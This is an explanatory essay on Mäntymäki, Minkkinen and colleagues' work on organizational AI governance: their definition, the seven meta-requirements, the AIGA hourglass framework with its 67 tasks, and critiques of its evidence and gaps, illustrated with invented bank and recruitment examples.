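# Meta-requirements for organizational AI governance frameworks: the design work of Matti Mäntymäki, Matti Minkkinen and colleagues

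## The problem and the project, 2020–2022

Organizational AI governance is the set of rules, practices, processes and tools by which an organization keeps its use of artificial intelligence in line with its aims, the law and its ethical principles. An AI governance framework is a structured description of what the organization must decide, do and check to achieve that. *Designing an AI Governance Framework* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2023) derived seven "meta-requirements", conditions that every organization's framework should meet. Five researchers, most of them at the University of Turku in Finland, wrote the paper, which appeared in the proceedings of that year's European Conference on Information Systems (ECIS), a meeting of researchers who study how organizations use information technology.

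The work came out of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA), a Finnish project that ran from 2020 to 2022 and brought together university researchers, companies and the Finnish Tax Administration. The researchers were concerned that organizations could choose among many lists of ethical principles for AI but found little in them to help a manager decide what to do about a particular system.

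### Why principles were not enough

In 2019 Anna Jobin and co-authors reviewed AI ethics guidelines and found them converging on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues drew on that review but judged the guidelines often ill-defined and liable to contradict one another.

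A hypothetical but ordinary company has promised "fairness" and uses a model to rank job applications. Somebody has to check the model, whether the developers who built it, the recruiters who rely on it or an outside auditor. They could do so once before launch, or again whenever the supplier retrains it. They also need a test, such as equal shortlisting rates for men and women, equal error rates, or just the absence of a gender field in the data. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it fails, somebody needs the authority to switch it off. Two managers could make these choices differently and both believe they had kept the promise.

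The University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Is Deciding for Us* (2022), an article about the AIGA project, describes a similar real case. An American system for analysing CVs rated applicants as best if they were named Jared and played lacrosse. A first name and a sport reveal a good deal about sex and social background, so a reviewer who only confirmed that the data had no gender field would have approved the system.

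The same article describes a Finnish case in which a company refused a man credit in 2015. He complained to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which in 2018 banned the company from using its AI-based method because it discriminated by native language and gender, among other things. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. The problem was raised by a rejected customer rather than the company, and the ban came three years after the refusal. A statement of principles would have made no difference unless somebody inside the company had the job of comparing decisions across groups.

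Matti Mäntymäki, who led the project, gave scale as a further reason for concern in the article. A system can process a million decisions practically as fast as one, he said, so a fault spreads much further than one loan officer's prejudice. He also noted that in Europe such systems usually recommend and a human decides, and he wondered how often the human departs from the recommendation. In the recruitment example, if recruiters nearly always accept the ranking, having a human make the final decision is a weak safeguard, and the company will only find this out if it tracks how often recruiters depart from the ranking.

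Principles also conflict. Mika Viljanen, the lawyer in the group, gave the example of two diagnostic systems, one that people can understand and that detects 90 percent of cases, and one that they cannot understand but that detects 98 percent. Transparency favours the first, while avoiding harm favours the second. A list containing both principles does not settle how much detection a hospital should give up to get a system people can understand. Somebody has to decide that, preferably before the hospital buys a system, and record the reasons.

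By then, researchers had begun to produce governance models for organizations, but Mäntymäki and colleagues observed that these typically dealt with one aspect, such as fairness, or one stage of development, such as design. The recruiting company's questions concern all the stages and several of the principles.

### A definition of organizational AI governance

Before building anything, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) set out to define their subject. In *Defining organizational AI governance*, they reviewed existing definitions and found that most concerned whole societies, with their laws and standards, and did not address how an organization should govern its own systems. The closest to their purpose came from Schneider and two co-authors (2020), who defined AI governance for businesses as the rules, practices and processes that keep a firm's AI serving its strategy and objectives.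 The group kept that core but objected that it largely omitted ethics and regulation. Under such a definition, a recruitment model that met the firm's hiring targets while discriminating against women could count as well governed.

In 2018, by contrast, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had said governance should ensure "the highest standards of behavior", an aim the Turku researchers found too vague to use. Peter Cihon and co-authors concentrated on large companies such as Alphabet and Amazon. The Turku researchers also wanted to cover smaller organizations that use AI but have little influence over how the technology develops.

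Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues define AI governance as "a system of rules, practices, processes, and technological tools" for keeping an organization's use of AI in line with its strategies, objectives and values, its legal obligations, and the principles of ethical AI it has adopted.

Several words in that definition carry more than they seem to:

- "System" means that the parts have to connect. A bias test is of little use if the result never reaches anyone who can stop the model.
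- "Technological tools" brings in software for detecting bias or explaining a model's output, which the earlier definitions had left out.
- "Use" covers everything from the first idea for a system through design and maintenance to its disposal, so the recruiting company still has governing to do after launch.

The various demands may also conflict. On that, the authors asked for careful consideration of trade-offs and gave no rule for making them.

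Because the definition refers to principles that the organization itself follows, a company can easily satisfy that part by adopting undemanding ones, and then only the legal part sets an external minimum. The same wording lets organizations with quite different values use the definition, which "the highest standards" would not. The article is an opinion paper, and the University of Turku's *Mika Viljanen* page lists it as non-refereed. It argues from the literature and reports no observations of companies, so its value depends on whether people can build on it.

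Most organizations that adopt AI already have committees and policies for other things, and Mäntymäki and colleagues considered where AI governance should fit among them. Corporate governance regulates how a company answers to its shareholders and other stakeholders. IT governance determines who may make decisions about information technology and who is accountable for them, and data governance does the same for data. The group placed AI governance within both corporate and IT governance, since AI systems are IT systems. They saw only a partial overlap with data governance, because AI systems take in and produce data, but their models and algorithms may fall outside what data governance normally covers. The practical aim was to reuse existing processes for AI governance wherever possible.

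In the recruitment example, the corporate code of conduct may already ban discrimination. IT governance determines who may approve the purchase of the ranking software, and data governance determines whether the supplier may train it on ten years of old applications. AI governance is left with testing the ranking itself and repeating the test as the model changes. The authors thought AI systems needed distinct governance tools for now because these systems learn and evolve, but allowed that IT governance might absorb AI governance as it matures.

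In *Defining organizational AI governance*, a plain-language summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Mäntymäki (2022) asks whether AI governance is just another layer of paperwork, and answers that AI systems need special safeguards because they are scalable and autonomous. This is a reasonable argument that existing IT controls may miss something, but it leaves open how much additional governance a small organization with two modest systems needs.

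### Design science research and meta-requirements

The authors wrote that a definition was only a first step and that organizations needed frameworks. They listed four kinds of work for the field: syntheses of the scattered literature, interviews and ethnographic studies of how organizations put principles into practice, practical tools and frameworks, and AI auditing. They suggested design science research for the tools and frameworks.

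Design science researchers build something to solve a practical problem and treat what they learn from building and assessing it as their finding, whereas much research on organizations tries to explain what already exists. What they build, called an artefact, may be software, a method, a model or a framework. Typically they state the problem, work out from earlier research what a solution would need, make a version, show it to the people who would use it, and revise it. A consultant might do all of that for a client, but a researcher must also state what was learned in a form that helps somebody else build a different artefact for the same kind of problem.

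Meta-requirements are one such form, and they apply to a whole class of things rather than a single one. Suppose a town wants a footbridge over its river. "This bridge must carry 300 people and leave four metres of clearance for boats" is an ordinary requirement. An engineer can check it against the drawings, but it is useless in the next town, where the river is narrower and has no boats. "A footbridge must carry the largest crowd that can fit on its deck, and must clear the tallest vessel that uses the water below" is a meta-requirement. It applies to all footbridges over navigable water, and each town adds its own numbers to get a requirement for its particular bridge.

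The same step works for governance. "The head of recruitment must retest the ranking model every March" is a requirement for one company's framework. A meta-requirement would be more general, such as "A framework must assign someone to retest each system after launch." This example is invented and simpler than the group's own meta-requirements. A tax authority and a bank could both follow it but choose different people, dates and tests.

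Generality makes a meta-requirement harder to test. If the footbridge stands for fifty years, the town knows that its design worked, but not that every clause of the general rule was necessary or that the rule would work as well on another river. To learn that, engineers need either many bridges, including some built without following the rule, or a convincing argument from theory. Designers of governance frameworks face the same problem, and they have far fewer frameworks to study.

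### The AIGA project

Business Finland, the Finnish government's agency for innovation funding, was the main funder of AIGA, through its AI Business programme. The University of Helsinki's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing* entry dates the project from 1 August 2020 to 31 December 2022, somewhat longer than the two years that Turku announced. The University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022* page gives the total budget as about €4.25 million, while its grant announcement, *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, gives it as about €4.5 million. For its part in the project, the University of Helsinki received just under €300,000 from Business Finland, plus €15,000 from DAIN Studios and €10,000 from Solita, two of the companies involved.

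The University of Turku coordinated the project, and the University of Helsinki was the other academic partner. Turku's School of Economics, Department of Future Technologies and Faculty of Law took part. Every list of partners includes the Finnish Tax Administration and the data or software consultancies DAIN Studios, Siili Solutions and Solita. Aivan Innovations, Talent Base, Zefort and Loihde Advisory appear in only some lists, as does the bank and insurer OP Financial Group, which was listed by April 2022. Each of the project's four work packages had both industry and university partners.

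According to the University of Turku, AIGA aimed to develop, with its partners, governance practices that would let organizations use AI responsibly and transparently. It also aimed to find out how to turn those practices into products and services, and what kind of business ecosystem might grow up around AI governance and auditing. Matti Minkkinen, a senior researcher on the project, told the university that nobody should see fairness and intelligibility as the opposite of making a profit. The researchers hoped that within about five years, organizations such as consulting firms would be auditing companies' use of AI.

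This arrangement let the researchers try their ideas on people who had to run AI systems, and by April 2022 they had tested their tools with OP Financial Group and the Tax Administration, among others. But several partners sold advice on data and AI and stood to gain from a market in AI governance. That matters when judging the results, because these partners had reason to want a framework that clients would find workable, and less reason to conclude that organizations could manage with very little AI governance.

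The project's main product was a governance framework built around the group's hourglass model. At the end of the project, Minkkinen (2023) and the consortium described six forces driving the field in *Roadmap to competitive and socially responsible artificial intelligence*. The first was the move from AI ethics principles to AI governance, and the group had been concerned with the gap between the two from the start.

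### The researchers

Mäntymäki, the project's principal investigator and the corresponding author of the 2023 paper, is a professor of information systems science at the Turku School of Economics. According to the University of Turku's *Matti Mäntymäki* page, he began his career surveying individual technology users and later moved on to qualitative research and to studying whole organizations. The project drew on his field's research on IT governance and its use of design science research.

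Minkkinen, the second author, holds a PhD in futures studies, according to the University of Turku's *Matti Minkkinen* page, and has worked on foresight methods and on European debates about privacy protection. That background is useful for designing a framework around the EU's AI Act, which was not yet law. His publications at the University of Turku include a 2022 paper that sorts design science research by the kind of artefact the researchers build. He is now a postdoctoral researcher in information systems science and holds the title of docent.

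Viljanen, a professor of private law, wrote his dissertation on how to quantify damages and came to AI through financial regulation and regulatory theory, as he explains in his University of Turku profile. Teemu Birkstedt, a professor of practice at Turku, came from industry. He had a long career at Nokia, where he developed data services for its mobile phones, and then co-founded an AI start-up, Bigdatapump, according to the University of Turku's *Teemu Birkstedt* page. Viljanen probably had the most influence on the legal part of the 2022 definition, and Birkstedt a good deal of influence on its attention to tools and working processes, but this is only a guess.

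Those four wrote the 2022 definition, and Markus Philipp Zimmer joined them for the 2023 paper. According to Leuphana University's *Prof. Dr. Markus Philipp Zimmer* page, he took his PhD at the Turku School of Economics with a study of digital transformation, done in cooperation with Mercedes-Benz, and is now an associate professor at the University of Agder in Norway. He studies how established organizations change when they adopt new technology.

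## The premises and the seven meta-requirements, 2023

Mäntymäki and colleagues published their paper in May 2023, a month before the ECIS conference in Kristiansand, Norway. They start from "research-based premises", statements drawn from earlier research, then describe how they designed a framework in the AIGA project, and arrive at seven meta-requirements. Only the abstract of the 18-page paper was available, and it lists neither the premises nor the requirements. It does give their conclusion that a governance framework must account for the characteristics of AI, its contexts, and the different sources of requirements. Their other writings suggest what they meant by each of these, but are not a substitute for the list.

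### What a framework has to take in

The most useful paper to read alongside the ECIS paper is *AI governance*, a literature review that Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues also published in 2023 as part of AIGA. They identified 1,071 publications, analysed 68 of them, and grouped their findings into the themes of technology, stakeholders and context, regulation, and processes. The first three themes are close to the ECIS paper's conclusion. They first submitted the review in January 2022, more than a year before the ECIS paper came out, so it probably influenced the premises, though this is inferred from the dates and the overlap in authors.

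In 2022, the group had already cited the characteristics of AI as its reason for wanting separate governance tools. An insurer might, for example, treat all its software alike and approve it once, at purchase. This works tolerably for a payroll program, which does the same thing until somebody changes it, but badly for a model that sorts insurance claims if the supplier retrains it every autumn on new data and nobody at the insurer reviews it again.

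Context could mean the industry, the organization or the particular use of a system. Birkstedt (2024) later made the idea more specific in his doctoral dissertation, *Governing artificial intelligence*. He studied organizations that provide AI-assisted services in high-risk fields and found seven factors that shaped how they governed AI: the number of AI systems, the industry, regulation, customers' expectations, culture and values, strategic priorities, and the maturity of the organization's technology and processes. A framework that applied one checklist to a model recommending films and a model recommending drug doses would ignore most of these factors, and would lead to unnecessary work on the film model or, more likely, too little scrutiny of the drug model.

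However, Birkstedt's factors explain why organizations govern AI differently without showing that they should. He also distinguished four approaches among organizations: differentiating, pragmatic, risk-taking and disinterested. A framework that adapts to everything about an organization will also adapt to its lack of interest. Having only one AI system is a good reason for a company to do without a standing committee, whereas managers' other priorities only explain why it has none. A useful requirement about context would therefore have to separate the circumstances that change how much governance a system needs from those that only change how much an organization wants to do.

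The 2022 definition already included an organization's own aims, as well as law and ethics, as sources of requirements. The ECIS paper aimed to help translate ethical principles into practice and to bring operations into line with the EU's AI Act. A bank that left its framework to the legal department might get a complete list of legal duties. But if the bank had also promised never to exploit customers in financial trouble, a model that steered people in arrears towards the bank's most expensive lawful loans would break that promise and still pass every check in the framework. A framework built only from the bank's ethical principles might well omit a record that the law obliges the bank to keep.

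These failures are easy to spot without a sophisticated theory, and a sceptic could fairly call the paper's general conclusion obvious. The paper's usefulness depends on how much more specific the seven requirements are. "Take context into account" gives a designer very little to work with, whereas "Set the depth of review by the harm a wrong output could do" (an invented example, not one of the seven) would at least let someone check whether a framework falls short.

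### From premises to requirements

A designer needs an aim to get from a premise, which describes how things are, to a requirement, which prescribes what a framework must contain. For example, if the premise is that AI systems can change after launch and the aim is to keep an organization's systems within the law, the framework must provide for checks after launch, because a check made before a change cannot detect its effects. It does not follow that the checks must happen yearly, or that someone other than the developers must make them. To justify the second requirement, the designer would need another premise, perhaps that developers tend to miss faults in their own work, and some evidence for it.

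A reader with the whole list could test each requirement by asking which premise it depends on. A requirement that depends on none of them came from somewhere else, though it might still be a good one. Mäntymäki and colleagues based the seven on the premises and the design method used in the project, not on the literature alone. Some of the support therefore has to come from the work with companies and the Finnish Tax Administration.

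The strength of the support from that work depends on who took part and what they changed. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, describe the ECIS paper as combining premises from the literature with insights from a project involving "organisational design partners". They credit it with involving practitioners in evaluation but don't give the number of participants. They do give numbers for two other studies, 12 for a 2022 study of meta-requirements for explainable feature selection (choosing which data a model uses, in a way people can follow) and 21 for a 2025 study on assessing whether AI systems conform to requirements. Partners who run AI systems are well placed to say that a proposed requirement is unworkable. They have less reason to propose one that would cost them money, so their approval is better evidence that a framework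 is workable than that it is strict enough.

The premises can only be as balanced as the research behind them. Several members of the Turku group later examined that balance in *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026). They compared 48 empirical academic studies with 27 documents of "grey literature", which is published outside academic journals, in this case by bodies such as standard-setters, audit firms, consultancies and think tanks. The academic studies tended to emphasize principles and what organizations do before they deploy a system. The grey literature gave more attention to policies, controls that an organization can put into operation, and oversight after deployment.

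The comparison has limits. Khan and colleagues searched for work published between January 2022 and March 2025, much of which is newer than the ECIS paper. One author did the coding, which the others discussed until they agreed, and they report differences of emphasis with considerable overlap. But if the earlier literature leaned the same way, premises drawn from it would have explained why a model should be fair but given little guidance on who should respond when it fails. That makes working with organizations a sensible decision, whatever the partners' incentives.

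The group's interviews lean instead toward front-runners. For one article in Birkstedt's dissertation, the researchers interviewed 13 such organizations, all already deploying AI, and identified four practices they used to turn ethical principles into action. Front-runners are an obvious source on good practice, but they are a poor guide to what a reluctant organization will do with the same framework.

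### Meeting the requirements and governing badly

An organization could very probably adopt a framework that meets all seven requirements, whatever their details, and still govern its AI badly, because the requirements apply to the framework and not to the conduct of the people who use it.

Suppose a city uses a model to select benefit claims for fraud investigation. The city's governance framework records that the supplier retrains the model, that most claimants are poor and few of them appeal, and that national law, council policy and the city's ethical principles apply. It names a reviewer and requires an annual review. The reviewer has half a day and no access to the underlying data, and reports to the director who bought the system. The framework includes everything the ECIS paper's conclusion requires, but the review will find nothing.

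Better requirements, such as giving reviewers access to data and the authority to suspend a system, would help narrow the gap. But a reviewer may hold that authority for ten years and never dare to use it, and no document can rule this out. To find out whether review works in practice, somebody has to check how many systems the reviewers stopped or sent back, and how often a customer discovered a fault before the organization did.

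The meta-requirements still make sense as necessary conditions. They can help find a gap in a framework, but finding none does not prove that the framework is adequate. The insurer and the bank described above could both use them this way. An organization that meets all seven would be wrong, however, to tell its customers that its AI is therefore well governed.

### Forty-three requirements and 128 practitioners

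In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues, who treat the ECIS paper as one of their closest methodological precedents, published a much larger set of meta-requirements on a narrower subject, robustness auditing. A system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. For example, a robust image classifier stays accurate on blurred or noisy pictures. An auditor judges whether the evidence supports a claim that a system is robust.

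They searched three academic databases and Google Scholar and found 2,890 records. Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts independently and agreed on 96 percent of them. The team then read the full texts, assessed their quality and kept 74 studies. From these they copied passages relevant to auditing, grouped the passages by the concern behind them, and turned the groups into requirements. They merged two groups when they amounted to the same requirement, and kept them apart when merging would have lost a separate responsibility, kind of evidence or decision. This gave 43 meta-requirements.

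A strength of the procedure is that outsiders can check it, because the team released records linking each requirement to the quotations it came from. Somebody who doubts that robustness audits need an independent reviewer can trace that requirement to quotations from twelve sources. This shows where the idea came from but doesn't prove it right, since twelve sources can share a mistake. The search was also slanted. To limit irrelevant results, the team required words such as "practitioner" and "interview" in the database searches, and they acknowledge that this could have excluded relevant studies.

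The Finnish set has seven broad requirements for governing every kind of AI system, while the other has 43 specific ones for auditing a single property. Either list could grow or shrink if its designers divided the subject differently, so the larger number does not by itself make that set more thorough.

Owotogbe and colleagues then surveyed researchers and practitioners with experience in AI and related work about the 43 requirements. They invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 (8.31 percent) answered. After the team removed unusable answers, 128 respondents remained, each of whom had rated every requirement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). About 81 percent of the 5,504 ratings were a 4 or a 5. The team counted a requirement as "strongly supported" if its median rating was at least 4 and at least three-quarters of respondents agreed with it. Forty-one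 requirements met both criteria, and the other two fell into the next category down, with at least 60 percent agreement.

The respondents also left 586 substantive comments, mostly about wording, boundaries and conditions for putting the requirements into practice. The team used these comments to add a forty-fourth requirement, on external components and dependencies in the supply chain. For instance, an organization may rely on another company's model without controlling when that company changes it. This addition may be the survey's most informative result, because a careful review of 74 studies had missed something that people in the field thought mattered. Nobody has rated the new requirement, since the team added it after the survey closed.

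The ratings are harder to interpret. They show that the respondents recognized these needs and that few objected to any of them. But respondents could endorse the entire list without giving anything up, so nearly uniform approval does little to distinguish essential requirements from desirable ones. One of the 43, for example, is that auditors should use standardized metrics "where available", which few people would be likely to oppose. Pilot participants needed 15 to 30 minutes for the questionnaire, which allows at most about 40 seconds per requirement, before counting the questions about their background. More than nine in ten of those invited did not answer, so the sample may well lean towards people who already cared about robustness auditing.

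A stricter survey could include plausible requirements that the literature does not support, to see whether respondents reject them, or make each respondent choose the ten they would keep if the audit had a small budget. The seven governance requirements would be worth testing the same way, and doing so would take little effort.

Even that would only measure opinion. Owotogbe and colleagues state that they have not yet evaluated whether their requirements are effective in real audits. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in several systems, giving some auditors a framework that meets the requirements and others one that does not, and counting the faults each group finds. Organizational governance is harder to test this way because faults can take years to come to light, as in the Finnish credit case. Organizations that adopt a careful framework are also likely to have been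 more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison with the rest would overstate the framework's effect.

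## The AIGA framework and its link to the requirements

The group published its framework before its requirements. Mäntymäki and three co-authors presented the hourglass model in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* in June 2022. They revised that paper in February 2023 and added the full list of 67 governance tasks as an appendix. The ECIS paper, which set out the requirements, followed in May 2023.

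Mäntymäki and colleagues based the seven requirements partly on the project's own design work. In the hourglass paper, they do not mention meta-requirements. They trace the framework to the literature on AI ethics, IT governance and IT life cycles, to their work with companies, and to the draft AI Act, against which they cross-checked each element. The group therefore seems to have drawn the requirements from building the framework, though it may have had some of them in mind earlier.

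Design scientists often derive requirements partly from building a framework, but that framework can then be expected to meet them, so a good match proves less. A harder test would be to apply the seven requirements to a framework that somebody else built, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Three layers

Earlier writers had also divided AI governance into layers, such as teams, organizations and industries. In the hourglass paper, Mäntymäki and colleagues took the individual AI system as the thing to govern and placed it inside an organization, which sits inside an environment.

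The environmental layer contains outside demands that an organization cannot directly control. The authors sort these roughly from most to least binding: law, then ethical principles and guidelines, then pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors. They had little research on stakeholders to draw on. They found no studies of citizens' awareness of AI governance and judged investors' awareness to be limited.

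In the organizational layer, managers decide what they want AI for, align this with the organization's wider strategy, and provide the necessary staff training and resources. They also state the organization's values and how much legal, reputational and other risk it will tolerate. Mäntymäki and colleagues want managers to be explicit about risk because ethical questions are rarely clear-cut and an organization may have to trade efficiency against privacy, for example. In this layer, the hospital in Viljanen's example would choose between its two diagnostic systems.

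In the AI system layer, designers and developers put all this into practice.

Demands mostly flow downwards. The organization interprets external demands and implements the result in its systems, much as sand passes through the neck of an hourglass. Some legal duties, such as keeping documentation, apply to the system itself, so the framework also has an arrow running directly from the environment to the system. Information also flows upwards, because managers need an overview of all their systems, and the organization can try to influence stakeholders and regulators. The hourglass image fits only the first of these flows, since sand neither rises nor goes around the neck. The upward flow still matters a great deal in practice, because managers who never hear about faults cannot tell whether the actual risk matches what they chose to tolerate.

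### Eight components and 67 tasks

The AI system layer has eight components. In the 2022 version, these components contained 34 broad processes, and the group kept a longer list on the project's website. The 2023 list divides the 67 tasks as follows.

| Component | Tasks | Number | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI system | T1–T16 | 16 | Registering the system, defining its use and users, setting metrics, approving and monitoring it |
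| B. Algorithms | T17–T30 | 14 | Similar steps for each algorithm inside the system |
| C. Data operations | T31–T39 | 9 | Sources, rights to use data, proxies, data quality |
| D. Risk and impacts | T40–T48 | 9 | Harms, discrimination, health, safety, fundamental rights |
| E. Transparency, explainability and contestability | T49–T53 | 5 | What people need to know and how they can challenge a decision |
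| F. Accountability and ownership | T54–T56 | 3 | Head of AI, system owner, algorithm owner |
| G. Development and operations | T57–T59 | 3 | Workflows, sign-offs, retirement of systems, links to other governance |
| H. Compliance | T60–T67 | 8 | Finding the relevant law, designing for it, checking compliance |

Each task is a short instruction, usually with somebody responsible for it. Under T1, for instance, the organization keeps a register of every AI system it is developing, is using or has retired. It gives each system an identifier and files the documents in the register.

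The group placed the tasks on a life cycle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has four stages: design and model development, verification, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The task list uses slightly different headings, which separate planning from building and place the decision to deploy (T13) under verification. It has 23 tasks under planning and design, 17 under building (including data preparation), 13 under verification, and 14 under operation and monitoring.

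Six of the components follow much the same pattern. The organization designs something, checks it, monitors it in use, and holds regular "health checks", which are broader reviews meant to catch slow deterioration or a change in the law. Mäntymäki and colleagues describe the exceptions, accountability and development operations, as needing effort at the design stage but not the same continuous monitoring. This is doubtful for accountability, because people change jobs and a system can easily lose its owner in its third year. The system health check (T11) covers eight subjects, including the system's users, its metrics and the health-check procedure itself, but not ownership.

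Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues meant the framework to be neutral between ethical positions while helping organizations build transparent, accountable, fair and harmless systems. Many of the tasks involve checking whether a metric, a use or a remaining risk fits the organization's own values and risk tolerance, but none of the 67 tasks covers setting that tolerance. Managers set it in the organizational layer, which the researchers describe in a few paragraphs without listing any tasks. The framework is therefore most detailed about the work of engineers and lawyers, and least detailed about deciding how much risk is too much. This leaves the same gap as the 2022 definition, because managers can set themselves an easy standard and then meet it.

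### Matching the framework to the three demands

The ECIS paper concludes that a framework must account for the characteristics of AI, its contexts, and the different sources of requirements. The hourglass paper explicitly lists biased data, intractability and lack of explainability as problems particular to AI, and it identifies law, guidelines and stakeholders as sources of requirements. However, matching particular tasks to the three demands is an inference from the task list.

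Much of the framework's detail comes from the characteristics of AI and would be almost entirely unnecessary for a payroll program. Under T32, the owners have to find out which proxies a machine-learning model has constructed from its data, since a postcode may stand in for ethnicity without anyone intending it. Under T41, they consider whether the model has detected patterns that do not exist. They test it on realistic data that it did not train on (T26), and later watch for data drift (T36), in which incoming data gradually stops resembling what the developers planned for.

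To account for context, the organization records what the system is for, what else people might use it for (T3), who uses it and whom it affects (T4), and the business and technical setting in which it runs (T5, T6). Every system gets an initial assessment of possible harms (T40), but only a system likely to have more than negligible effects on health, safety or fundamental rights needs the fuller assessment in T42. This is fairly close to a rule that sets the depth of review by the harm a wrong output could do. However, the system owner is responsible for the initial assessment, and an owner in a hurry has a reason to judge the effects negligible and avoid the fuller one.

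The sources of requirements have their own layer in the hourglass model, but the tasks cover them unevenly. All eight compliance tasks concern law, as does a task on discrimination (T43). Stakeholder expectations have one main task (T49), which covers only transparency, explanation and the chance to contest decisions. Ethical guidelines have no task of their own and are covered through the values the organization has adopted. A company could therefore follow the list without ever asking the people its system affects what they consider fair.

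### A bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a Finnish bank wants a model to score consumer loan applications. The bank and its figures are invented, but the roles and tasks come from the framework.

The main outside demand comes from Finnish equality law, which forbids treating people less favourably because of their language, age or other personal characteristics, even through a rule that looks neutral, unless there is a legal justification. Customers also want to know why the bank refused them.

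In response to these demands, the board decides that it wants faster decisions and will accept a slightly less accurate model if that model treats language groups alike and staff can explain its refusals. It also requires the bank to investigate if approval rates for Finnish and Swedish speakers with similar incomes and repayment records differ by more than two percentage points. This threshold is the board's judgement about when a difference is too large to put down to chance. It does not permit a small amount of discrimination, since the board has no power to tolerate breaches of the law.

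The head of AI (T54) then makes sure the bank registers the system and assigns the roles (T2). The head of consumer lending becomes the system owner (T55), and a senior data scientist becomes the algorithm owner (T56). The system owner records that the model is for loans of up to €20,000 and notes that the marketing department might want the scores for its credit-card offers (T3). The bank's lawyers set out the legal constraints before anyone starts building (T60, T61).

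While looking for proxies (T32), the data scientist notices that in parts of the country a postcode predicts an applicant's native language well. The initial assessment (T40) has already shown that the model could affect people's rights, so the lawyers take part in a fuller assessment (T42). The bank also tests the model's decisions on past applications (T43) and finds a gap of four points. Under T44, the bank should first try to eliminate a harm, then reduce what it cannot eliminate, then mitigate the effects of what remains, and finally manage the consequences. The data scientist removes the postcode, and the gap falls to one point. The model now predicts defaults slightly less well, which the board has already agreed to accept.

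Before launch, the bank sets up a way for refused applicants to see the reasons and ask a person to reconsider (T50). It also sets up an automatic alarm at two points (T45, T46). The lawyers document that the system complies with the law (T65), and the system owner reads the file and approves it (T13). The alarm goes off fourteen months later during routine monitoring (T47). The system owner has to respond, and the board should hear about it, because the board may need to reconsider how it balanced accuracy against equal treatment.

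In the real Finnish credit case, the framework would have given somebody inside the company the job of looking for such a gap.

The example also shows two weaknesses in the framework. First, no task provides for a review by somebody independent of the system's owners, although lawyers take part at several points and an ethics adviser should join the initial assessment of a riskier system. This omission is surprising in a project with "auditing" in its name. In the example, the head of consumer lending, who probably has lending targets to meet, oversees the assessments, approves the system and decides what to do about the alarm. Second, the tasks do not settle which comparison to make. The imaginary board chose the language groups, the adjustment for income and the two-point trigger, and a different board could have chosen a comparison that showed no gap.

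### Evidence from practice

The published evidence that the framework works is thin. Mäntymäki and colleagues report that they developed the model with industry partners and tested it with a large Finnish financial company. They also developed and tested the operational elements with AI practitioners over several rounds. They do not name the company or report how many systems the test covered, how long it lasted, what the staff found difficult or what they changed as a result. The company may have been OP Financial Group, which had tried the project's tools by April 2022, but this is a guess.

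A large financial company is also a favourable place for a test because it already has lawyers, risk managers and a supervisor that expects documentation. Many of the 67 tasks would formalize work its staff already do. A successful test there would therefore be weak evidence that the framework would work for a retailer or a small town that has none of these. Mäntymäki and colleagues described the hourglass paper as an overview that needed further work before organizations could put it into practice, and they called for comparative case studies. Outside the group, Francis Burns and colleagues at Laurea University of Applied Sciences in Finland have examined whether the framework could help one cybersecurity platform comply with the AI Act.

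Birkstedt, who helped design the framework, completed his dissertation on organizational AI governance in November 2024, 21 months after the group released the 67 tasks. None of its four articles evaluates the framework. Birkstedt also wrote that AI governance, unlike IT governance, had no existing models like COBIT, a long-established framework for controlling an organization's IT. Coming from one of the designers, this suggests that the framework had not become a standard.

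The seven factors that Birkstedt found to shape governance also suggest where the framework would fit badly. One is the number of AI systems. Six of the tasks mainly set something up for the whole organization, such as the two registers and the post of head of AI. The other 61 recur for each system or algorithm, so a company with 20 systems faces more than 1,200 pieces of work, although some are small. A bank can divide these among its departments, but a firm of forty people would be tempted to do the work properly for the first system and copy the documents for the other nineteen. The requirements are somewhat lighter for software that an organization buys, since it has to identify and assess the algorithms only as far as its access allows. But the framework gives little guidance on which tasks a small organization could safely skip. Of Birkstedt's four approaches, the disinterested one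 is the hardest for any framework to deal with, because an organization that takes it has little reason to start on the tasks.

### Before and after launch

The academic studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed leaned towards principles and the period before deployment. They typically covered topics such as testing data for bias and "quality gates" that a model must pass before release. The practice documents from standard-setters, consultancies and similar bodies had more on monitoring, regular updates and responding to incidents. Khan and colleagues advised organizations to draw on both, because risks could otherwise emerge at a stage that nobody was governing.

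Academics developed the AIGA framework with companies, and its treatment of principles is closer to that of the practice documents than the academic ones. Its tasks consist largely of roles, workflows, sign-offs and alarm thresholds, and it mostly leaves the ethical reasoning behind them to the organization.

Of the framework's 67 tasks, 30 (45 percent) concern the system's life after launch. Fourteen of these, about a fifth of all tasks, take place once the system is in operation. The other 16 prepare for operation by setting up the metrics, version control, monitoring and health checks that the system will need later. The framework therefore shares the academic leaning on timing less than the 14 operational tasks alone would suggest. The counts also don't reflect how long each task lasts. Defining a use case may take a week, while monitoring may continue for ten years.

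The tasks are less balanced in content than in number. The instructions for designing a monitoring process specify metrics, alarm thresholds, responsibilities and a procedure for dealing with problems. The instructions for the monitoring itself are usually two sentences long and say that the organization should carry out its plan and that the owner should take "appropriate measures" if something is wrong. Four of these tasks (T15, T47, T52 and T66) mention faults that "version control processes" disclose, although the tasks concern performance, impacts, transparency and compliance. The phrase seems to be left over from the version-control task, which suggests that the authors drafted this part more hastily.

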